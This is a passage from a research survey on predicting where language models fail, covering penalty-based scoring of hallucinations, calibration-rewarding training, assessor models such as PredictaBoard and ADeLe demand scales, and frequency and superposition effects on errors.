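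The effect on rankings is visible in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |

o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, but it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The last column shows that GPT-5-mini had at least as much knowledge and scored lower on accuracy because it abstained.

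Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding a penalty for errors and stating it in every question. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. The average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points (the preprint misprints this as 2). Someone who is 80% sure gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering, while someone who is 70% sure loses 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost 1 point, a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9, and a threshold of 0 restores ordinary marking. Awarding $t$ points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

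This rule rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the earlier example, Models A and B each answered 80 of 100 questions correctly. At $t = 0.75$, Model A answers everything, because it is always 80% confident, and scores $80 - 20 \times 3 = 20$. Model B answers only the 75 questions on which it is 95% confident and scores $72 - 3 \times 3 = 63$. Under ordinary marking, skipping the other 25 questions would have lowered Model B's score by 8 points.

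Unlike a plain confidence score, a test that states its penalty for errors also measures whether a model changes its behaviour when the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every threshold $t$, it answers when its chance of being right is above $t$ and abstains otherwise.

### Results when errors cost points

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed.

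| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 not stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated | Score, penalty stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring deducted a point for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score. Telling the models about the penalty also helped, most of all with Grok 4.

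Higher penalties for errors revealed that the models were overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

Some developers and testers now penalise errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark, also tracks wrong answers separately. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on it of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates must be shares of the questions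 a model did not get right, because GPT-5.5 also answered 57% of all the questions correctly. The figures are secondhand, and the site made an error in its own calculations from them, so they are only a rough sign that newer models still differ greatly in how often they guess.

### Objections to the argument

Search tools reduce hallucinations by letting a model look up facts it would otherwise guess. But Kalai and colleagues argue that search doesn't eliminate the problem, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever the search fails, and some questions have no available answer.

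Another difficulty is that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be for them. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without stated penalties are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model that follows a written penalty rule in a test may still misjudge the stakes of a medical question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" treats all errors as equally serious and ignores hedged answers.

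The evidence that benchmarks cause models to guess is indirect. Ordinary scoring clearly rewards guessing, and the SimpleQA experiment shows that a useful safeguard can look bad under it. But the experiment didn't include retraining a model under the new scoring rule, so it doesn't show how much hallucination would fall if leaderboards adopted that rule.

Yona and colleagues raise the more basic problem that penalizing wrong answers encourages a model to withhold them but doesn't help it identify them. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the share would drop below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The methods they reviewed mostly scored between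 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions.

Yona and colleagues recommend that models keep giving doubtful answers but hedge them. If a model would contradict its answer in four samples out of ten, it should say that it is unsure. This keeps the right answers available to users, who then have to decide what to do with the doubtful ones. Like repeated sampling, hedging can't help with a false answer that the model gives every time. They accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They reply to the complaint that users dislike constant hedging by saying that a model can flag one date or one line of code without hedging the rest.

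Others hope that better methods will find internal signals of truth that current methods miss. Yona and colleagues doubt that such signals exist for every rare fact.

### Training on a model's own record

One remedy is to train a model on how often it has been right. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a confidence equal to its measured accuracy. In one example, it correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the confidence it should state is 19%, because the target reflects its record rather than this one answer. The training also worked with words instead of numbers. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" did very slightly better than "low" and "high", so the model did not need words that already expressed confidence. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on 30 sampled answers per question follows the same principle.

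The weakness of this approach is that the labels go out of date. Yona and colleagues point out that a fixed training set may still label a question "I don't know" after the model has learned the answer, which trains the model to express unwarranted doubt.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, 2026) avoid fixed labels by testing the model again at every step. They create many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. They ask each copy trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer to each one. They then update the model towards the changes that earned the highest rewards.

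| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Answers incorrectly | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward turns this into Kalai and colleagues' rule at $t = 0.5$, which gives 1 for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the reward depended only on accurate self-assessment, a model could earn it by giving wrong answers on purpose and truthfully saying that it didn't know.

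To measure self-knowledge, Park and colleagues use a statistic called $d'$, which is 0 when "I know" carries no information:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of correctly answered questions that the model said it knew, $F$ is the share of wrongly answered questions that it said it knew, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Training raised $d'$ in all five small open models that Park and colleagues tried. For Qwen2.5 3B it rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of three commercial models. Accuracy rose in four of the five models and fell by one percentage point in the other. Park and colleagues report that the gains carried over to other datasets and languages. The trained Qwen2.5 3B was still wrong on 30% of the questions it claimed to know.

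Among the commercial models, GPT-5.2 was overconfident and claimed to know the answers to about 77% of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious. It said it didn't know the answers to 18% of the questions, but got 82% of those right when asked to answer. Whether a model abstains too much depends on the penalty for an error. Claude's caution would have lowered its average score from 0.86 to 0.75 if the penalty were 1 point, but raised it from 0.32 to 0.46 if the penalty were 9 points.

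### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues build calibration into the reward for reinforcement learning. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

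The last term is smallest when $c = p$, so the model earns the most by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were rewarded for the Brier score alone, an answer given with an honest confidence of 60% would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get the highest possible score, 0. Some scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. The logarithmic rule also favours honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. Adding it to the correctness reward would give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 a higher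 expected reward than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The reward is closely related to the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Suppose an examiner picks $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and awards $t$ points for abstaining, and the model answers whenever $c > t$. Its average score is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}R$. Training with this reward therefore optimizes the model's average score across the full range of penalties.

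Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would face real uncertainty. They compared their reward with the ordinary one, and with training a second model to judge the first model's answers. The out-of-distribution columns average results on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

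| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, out of distribution | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

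The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. Unlike ordinary training, it also made the model's confidence informative. Calibration improved out of distribution too, but the ECE was still large at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

In a second experiment, which trained the model on mathematics problems, the Brier reward lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Out of distribution, it lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the ordinary reward. One variant was first trained on 500 written examples of how to reason about uncertainty. It had the best calibration, but its out-of-distribution accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training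 made the model lose other skills.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from having the model analyse its uncertainty. When the model trained with the ordinary reward had to write this analysis before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, and skipping it cut token use by more than half.

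These experiments used a small model from 2024, and larger models may respond differently. However, good calibration may not require a large model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model with 4 billion parameters could learn to be about as well calibrated as frontier models. The paper also suggests that recognising limits may be easier for a small model, because a model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer.

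Discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, remains harder to improve than calibration. A model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier reward still had an AUROC just below 0.7 on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. That is close to the 0.71 in Yona and colleagues' simulation, where cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant giving up about half of the right answers.

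## Predicting failure from the features of a task

Even a model trained to report its confidence honestly gives high confidence to many wrong answers. Another way to find questions a model is likely to get wrong is to record which ones it has answered correctly and look for features that correlate with failure. One can then use those features to estimate the risk of failure on a new question without querying the model.

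### How an assessor works

An assessor, the kind of separate predictor introduced in the first section, learns from a list of instances on which someone has already marked the model's answers. For each one it sees features $x$, such as the text of the question or ratings of its difficulty, and it outputs a probability of success:

$$a(x) \approx P(v = 1 \mid x)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The assessor requires marked answers only during training.

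Suppose a company sets a threshold of 0.9. A program computes $a(x)$ for each new request, sends the model only those that score at least 0.9, and passes the rest to a person. The score depends only on the request, so the program can reject a request before the model uses any computing time or takes any action. Pacchiardi and colleagues give another reason for hiding the answer from the assessor. Training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive, and an assessor that never receives an answer can't be misled by it. They allow assessors to use the activations a question produces, so the activation probes described earlier would count as assessors.

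An assessor can't use evidence that appears only in the answer, such as a mistake in the working. It also gives the same forecast for every attempt at a question, even if the model is right on only some of them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite encouraging early results. In one study, small language models predicted the performance of larger ones on certain tasks well enough to almost halve errors and computing costs. In another, which covered more than 100 tasks, assessors predicted success better than the models' own confidence did. An assessor normally needs a new set of marked answers for each new model, but sharing information across many models can reduce the number of answers needed.

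### PredictaBoard

*PredictaBoard*, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores a model and an assessor as a pair. Scoring the assessor alone would favour a model that always fails, because its results are perfectly predictable. The benchmark therefore uses an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the model's accuracy on the instances the assessor accepts against the share it rejects. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, where the assessor rejects nothing, and rises if the assessor rejects mostly errors.

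A user who can tolerate an error rate of $\epsilon$ wants to know how much work the pair can accept within that limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region. If $A_\tau$ is the set of instances with $a(x) \ge \tau$, out of $n$ in total, then

$$\text{region}(\epsilon) = \max_\tau \left\{ \frac{|A_\tau|}{n} \;:\; \text{error rate on } A_\tau \le \epsilon \right\}$$

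We can illustrate this with Models A and B from the first section, which both got 80 of 100 questions right, by treating their confidence as the assessor's output. If we accept only Model B's 75 high-confidence answers, the error rate is 4%, so its region covers 75% of the questions at a tolerance of either 5% or 10%. Model A has the same confidence in every answer, so we can only accept all of them, with a 20% error rate, or none. Its region is therefore empty at both tolerances.

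The researchers collected the results of 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They trained the assessors on some of these questions and used the rest to test prediction on familiar material. To test prediction out of distribution, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems for which they had results from 38 of the models. They converted each question's text into numbers in four ways and trained three types of classifier on each version, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor.

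Most of these assessors did about as well as chance on familiar material, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Several pairs had a large valid region at a 20% error tolerance, but the regions shrank drastically at 10% and 5%. At stricter tolerances, every assessor's valid region was close to zero. Regions were smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, and the best pairs there differed from the best pairs on MMLU-Pro.

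The drop is sudden because an assessor must catch a much larger share of the model's errors to reach a lower error rate. The best model was right on 75% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Even an assessor that never rejected a right answer would have to catch a quarter of this model's errors to reach an error rate of 20% among the answers it accepted, two thirds to reach 10%, and 84% to reach 5%. A real assessor must also reject many right answers to catch that many errors.

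### When a weaker system is safer

Pacchiardi and colleagues use a self-driving example to argue that a less accurate but predictable system can be safer, and they extend the argument to question answering. In their illustration, System A answers 66% of questions correctly and System B 50%, but System B's assessor is much better, with a Brier score of 0.029 against 0.132. System B is therefore preferable for a user with a low tolerance for errors, who can rely on it for a larger share of the questions.

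This argument holds only if someone can handle the rejected questions. Even a perfect assessor for System B would send half of the questions elsewhere, which might be acceptable in an office with spare experts but not in a clinic with none. The assessor must also keep working when the questions change, and the results on BIG-Bench Hard are discouraging. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that people may trust a system too much because it has an assessor.

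### Rating what a question demands

The assessors in PredictaBoard worked from numerical representations of a question's text, which capture its wording and topic. Two chemistry questions may have similar representations even if one requires a definition and the other a long calculation. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, instead rate how much of each ability a question requires. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5+.

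| Group | Number of scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities | 11 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, modelling other minds |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences, social sciences, everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | Atypicality (how uncommon the task is), volume (how long it takes a person) |

A separate measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance of being wrong when guessing. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options.

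The scales are meant to be comparable. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so level 2 means one person in 10 and level 4 means one in 1,000. The researchers did not measure these proportions, and one of their examples doesn't fit the rule. They suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be at level 4 for modelling other minds, but most five-year-olds pass it. In this test, one has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it.

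OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the questions, using a rubric for each scale that included three example questions per level. Five of the researchers also rated samples of 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

The full collection contains 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. These instances are cleaner than ordinary requests to a language model. The researchers removed more than a quarter of the original 21,996 instances, mostly because GPT-4o judged the question or its answer key to be poor or because two grading models could not clearly agree on whether an answer was right. They also excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones. Failures on vague requests may be harder to predict than failures on the remaining questions.

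### Ability profiles

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on these questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. To estimate knowledge of natural sciences, for example, they take the questions at each level of that scale on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level $l$:

$$P(\text{success at level } l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(l-\theta)}}$$

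Here $k$ is the steepness of the curve and $\theta$ is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for this estimate. Adding many more level-5 questions would have lowered its accuracy to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed.

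The 18 abilities make up a model's ability profile. Larger models had higher abilities on the knowledge scales, while reasoning models did better on quantitative and logical reasoning, on identifying relevant information and on modelling other minds. The last result is based on only about 300 questions.

A preprint with the same title, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), shows how to compare a profile with a question's demands. Suppose there are only four scales, a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0).

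| Scale | Model's ability | Question's demand | Ability minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model will probably fail, because the question demands much more on scale 2 than the model can manage. Its spare ability on scale 3 doesn't help if the question needs both abilities. The model would probably succeed if someone simplified the question so that its demand on scale 2 fell to 1, or if a new version of the model had an ability of 5 on that scale. If the demand fell only to 2, the model's chance of success would be about one half.

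Profiles can also explain why a model's scores differ across benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier OlymMATH problems but much more scientific knowledge, which accounts for the model's slightly lower score on GPQA.

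A benchmark's name is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail. Zhou and colleagues found that each of the 20 benchmarks missed some of the abilities it claimed to test, tested other abilities as well, or both. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions varied most in how much text the model had to search through.

### How well demands predict success

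To make numerical forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of the 15 models. Each assessor was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and took the 18 demands and unguessability as inputs. They compared these assessors with two that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that used averaged word embeddings (numerical representations of words), and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

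They tested the assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The preprint averages the results over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks: AUROC | ECE | New tasks: AUROC | ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
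| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model distinguished successes from failures as well as the demand-based assessor did, but its probabilities were less accurate. The demand ratings were most useful on new benchmarks, where the embedding-based assessor did slightly worse than chance. That assessor may have learned which topics a model was good at, which helps little when a new benchmark covers different topics.

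The demand-based assessor also trains quickly, taking about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. But before the assessor can make a prediction, an annotating model must rate each new question on every scale, which could take more computation than letting the assessed model attempt the question. Rejecting a request in advance may therefore save no computation, though it can still prevent a harmful action.

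An AUROC of 0.84 over 20 benchmarks may overstate how well the assessor identifies errors within a single kind of work. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark to 98.9% on date arithmetic. If all 20 benchmarks had been the same size, a predictor using only GPT-4o's average accuracy on each benchmark would have had an AUROC of about 0.81. The demand-based assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.88, so it adds information, but much of its success could come from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. This may partly explain why the assessors in PredictaBoard, which had to distinguish errors from successes within one benchmark, looked so much worse.

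### Question format and familiarity

Some of the assessor's predictive power has little to do with the abilities a question demands. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) trained an assessor on only atypicality, volume and unguessability, and report that it still predicted success fairly well. A model may do well on a common question because it saw something similar in training, and may fail a long one because it has more chances to make a mistake, even if each step is easy. On a question with four options, it will be right a quarter of the time by guessing.

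Unguessability was the second most useful of the 19 inputs. It helps on a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions, but would help much less in an office where nearly every request is open-ended. Atypicality has a different weakness, because GPT-4o had to estimate how common a question was without access to the other models' training data.

The most useful input was a scale called "calibrating knowns and unknowns", which rates how much a question requires recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. An assessor that used only the six most useful inputs had an AUROC 0.01 to 0.03 lower on average. For OpenAI's o1 on new benchmarks, however, the AUROC was 0.737 with six inputs, higher than the 0.710 the preprint reports with all 19. Some of the extra ratings may have made the assessor rely on patterns that did not hold on new benchmarks.

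### Changing the annotating model

The scales would be less general than they seem if the ratings depended heavily on GPT-4o's strengths and weaknesses, so Zhou and colleagues had other models rate the questions too. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o's, at 0.83, and predicted success about equally well. Ratings from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed less, at 0.74, and predicted success moderately worse. The method therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o in particular, but it does need a capable model to rate the questions.

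GPT-4o's success was also the easiest to predict, which may be because of how the researchers cleaned the data. They kept only questions on which the two graders clearly agreed about GPT-4o's answer, so its marks probably contained fewer mistakes than the other models' did. This explanation is likelier than that GPT-4o's ratings partly reflected what was difficult for GPT-4o itself, because the two assessors that didn't use the ratings also predicted GPT-4o best.

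A harder test would be to have a model rate questions it can't solve. A model that doesn't see why a problem is difficult may give it too low a level. The human ratings can't fully settle this, because some of the questions were beyond the human annotators' expertise.

### Failures without a matching scale

ADeLe's scales can predict a failure only if it is related to something they measure. They would probably miss DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Almost anyone who can read can answer the question, so its demands should be low, and an assessor trained on demand ratings would probably predict success. The model's difficulty came at least partly from processing tokens instead of letters, and ADeLe has no scale for that.

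Ratings based on human difficulty are generally of limited use for predicting the failures that surprise people most. Those failures occur on questions that people find easy, which get low demand ratings almost by definition. An assessor that uses these ratings can learn that a model sometimes fails on easy questions, but it can't predict which ones unless their ratings differ. Zhou and colleagues also point out in their supplement that two wordings of a question can get the same ratings but different answers.

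The first version of ADeLe covers only text, so it can't rate the visual tasks that caused most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*. It also lacks a scale for navigation. Adding scales would help with known gaps like these, but someone has to notice a weakness before writing a rubric for it.

### Ranking domains without marked answers

An assessor can also estimate a model's accuracy in a whole domain. Suppose a law firm has 200 past questions in each of several areas of law but no answer key. It could have a model rate their demands and then average the assessor's predictions over the set $D$ of questions in each area:

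$$\text{expected accuracy in } D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a(x)$$

If the result were 0.92 for employment law and 0.71 for tax, the firm would know to check the tax answers first. An assessor can be useful for this even if it is mediocre at spotting individual errors, because many of its mistakes cancel out in the average. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues mention estimates for whole batches of questions as one reason good calibration matters.

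The demand-based assessor's average ECE of 0.037 on new benchmarks is encouraging, but its ranking could still be wrong. An ECE pooled over several benchmarks can be low even if the assessor overestimates the model's success rate on one by 10 points and underestimates it on another by 10 points. The firm would still need to mark a sample of answers in each area to check the ranking.

Published results from other models may predict failure as well as demand ratings do, or better, since Blandfort and Pawar found them a good guide to a model's weak subjects. But these results are available only for domains where someone has marked other models' answers, while demand ratings can be made for a domain that nobody has tested.

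### Newer models and higher scales

The most accurate model in the ADeLe study, a December 2024 version of o1 run at its low reasoning setting, answered 84.3% of the questions correctly. Few questions reached level 5, and the best models often succeeded even on those, so the data contain little evidence about the limits of their abilities. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed every model would fail. This point has as much weight as all the real data together, so an estimated ability above 5 depends partly on that assumption.

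Reasoning models were also harder to predict on new benchmarks. In the preprint, the demand-based assessor had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73 for the six reasoning models, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama 3.1 405B. The leading models of 2026 also reason before they answer, so the lower range is the better guide to how predictable they are.

The ratings don't go out of date when a new model appears, because they describe the questions. A tester can run the new model on the same collection, or on a reduced version with 6,179 questions, and train a new assessor. But a very strong model would make too few errors on these questions for the assessor to learn much.

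Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales without changing the existing levels. Annotators would rate each question with the current rubric, then apply a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, only to questions rated 5+. They also suggest adding harder questions, some adapted from the expert-level test *Humanity's Last Exam*, and writing rubrics for images, for agents and for tendencies that affect safety. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the preprint and invites other researchers to help define new versions.

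The note also compares ADeLe with other general scales. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, which is similar to ADeLe's volume scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. The OECD has experts rate each system on several scales. The ADeLe Team argues that a single number predicts less than a profile and that expert judgements should be checked against actual results. The team's results support using several scales to predict benchmark answers, but they don't show that the profiles would predict failures in long tasks, where a model must also recover from its earlier mistakes.

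## Searching for failure regions nobody has listed

Rating scales such as ADeLe's can reveal only the weaknesses that someone has already thought to rate. One way to find others is to predict where a model will fail from how it was made, then test those predictions. Another is to collect many of the model's errors and look for what they have in common.

### What training predicts

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that pretraining on internet text affects everything a model does later, even tasks in which probability should play no part. They predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, and worse when the right answer is improbable text. They expected improbable inputs to hurt performance too, but less.

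Rare tasks should be harder because the model has seen fewer examples of them. The prediction about answers comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Only one sentence fits a coded message, so the first factor on the right should be 0 for every other sentence. But a model's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it estimates that factor as 0.9 for the correct sentence, which is unusual, and 0.05 for a wrong sentence that is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The two products are in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the correct sentence gets a probability of only 15%.

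McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple rule can solve. They varied the probability of the text by taking 100 sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffling the words.

| Task for GPT-4 | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a letter-shift cipher, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
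| Reversing a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, by frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in a letter-shift cipher, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Internet users often hide puzzle hints by shifting each letter 13 places, and rarely use other shifts. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters were shifted 13 places, but when the same sentence was shifted 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

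Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task, though a gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. Its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers, and on two tasks it used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, despite nearly equal accuracy.

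Frequency still mattered in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), in which models had to restore East Asian expressions whose parts had been shuffled. They restored 36.8% of the most frequent expressions in simplified Chinese and 14.7% of the least frequent. In Korean the rates were 10.8% and 2.4%.

We can use these predictions to tell which of two cases will be harder, but not whether a model will fail. A current model that writes and runs a short program can decode any shift equally well, and McCoy and colleagues suggest running code as a possible remedy. Output probability is also hard to use as a warning sign because it depends on the right answer, which the user doesn't have. The user can only recognise kinds of request that tend to have improbable answers, such as copying out garbled text exactly.

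### What a model's geometry predicts

In *Adversarial Concept Search* (listed by ICML as *Lossy Superposition*), Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for failures peculiar to one model. They start from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. A model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions can't all be at right angles. In theory, a model can still separate the concepts perfectly, because only a few are active at once. Lu and colleagues suppose that real models separate them imperfectly, and that two concepts with similar directions interfere when a question needs both.

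Their interference score for a set $S$ of directions $a_i$ is

$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S,\, j\neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

For two directions, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at a right angle and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

To predict whether a model can give the birth year of the author of *1984*, the researchers ask it separately who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They record its activations on each question and compute the score without running the combined question. They use only cases in which the model answers both parts correctly, so any failure comes from combining them. For facts in other languages, they compare the activations for the English question with directions typical of text in the other language.

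The table gives some of the results as PR-AUC, for which a random ranking scores the same as the failure rate.

| Test | Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
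| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

Of the ten languages, Dutch had the largest gain for Llama 3.2 3B and Korean the smallest. The score did worse than a random ranking in only one of the 30 combinations of model and language, Chinese on Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may recall some facts in Chinese without going through English.

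They also trained small models from scratch on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", so they knew exactly what each model had seen. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with errors than did the frequency of the concepts or of their pairings. The interference score therefore seems to contain information that simple counts of the training data don't.

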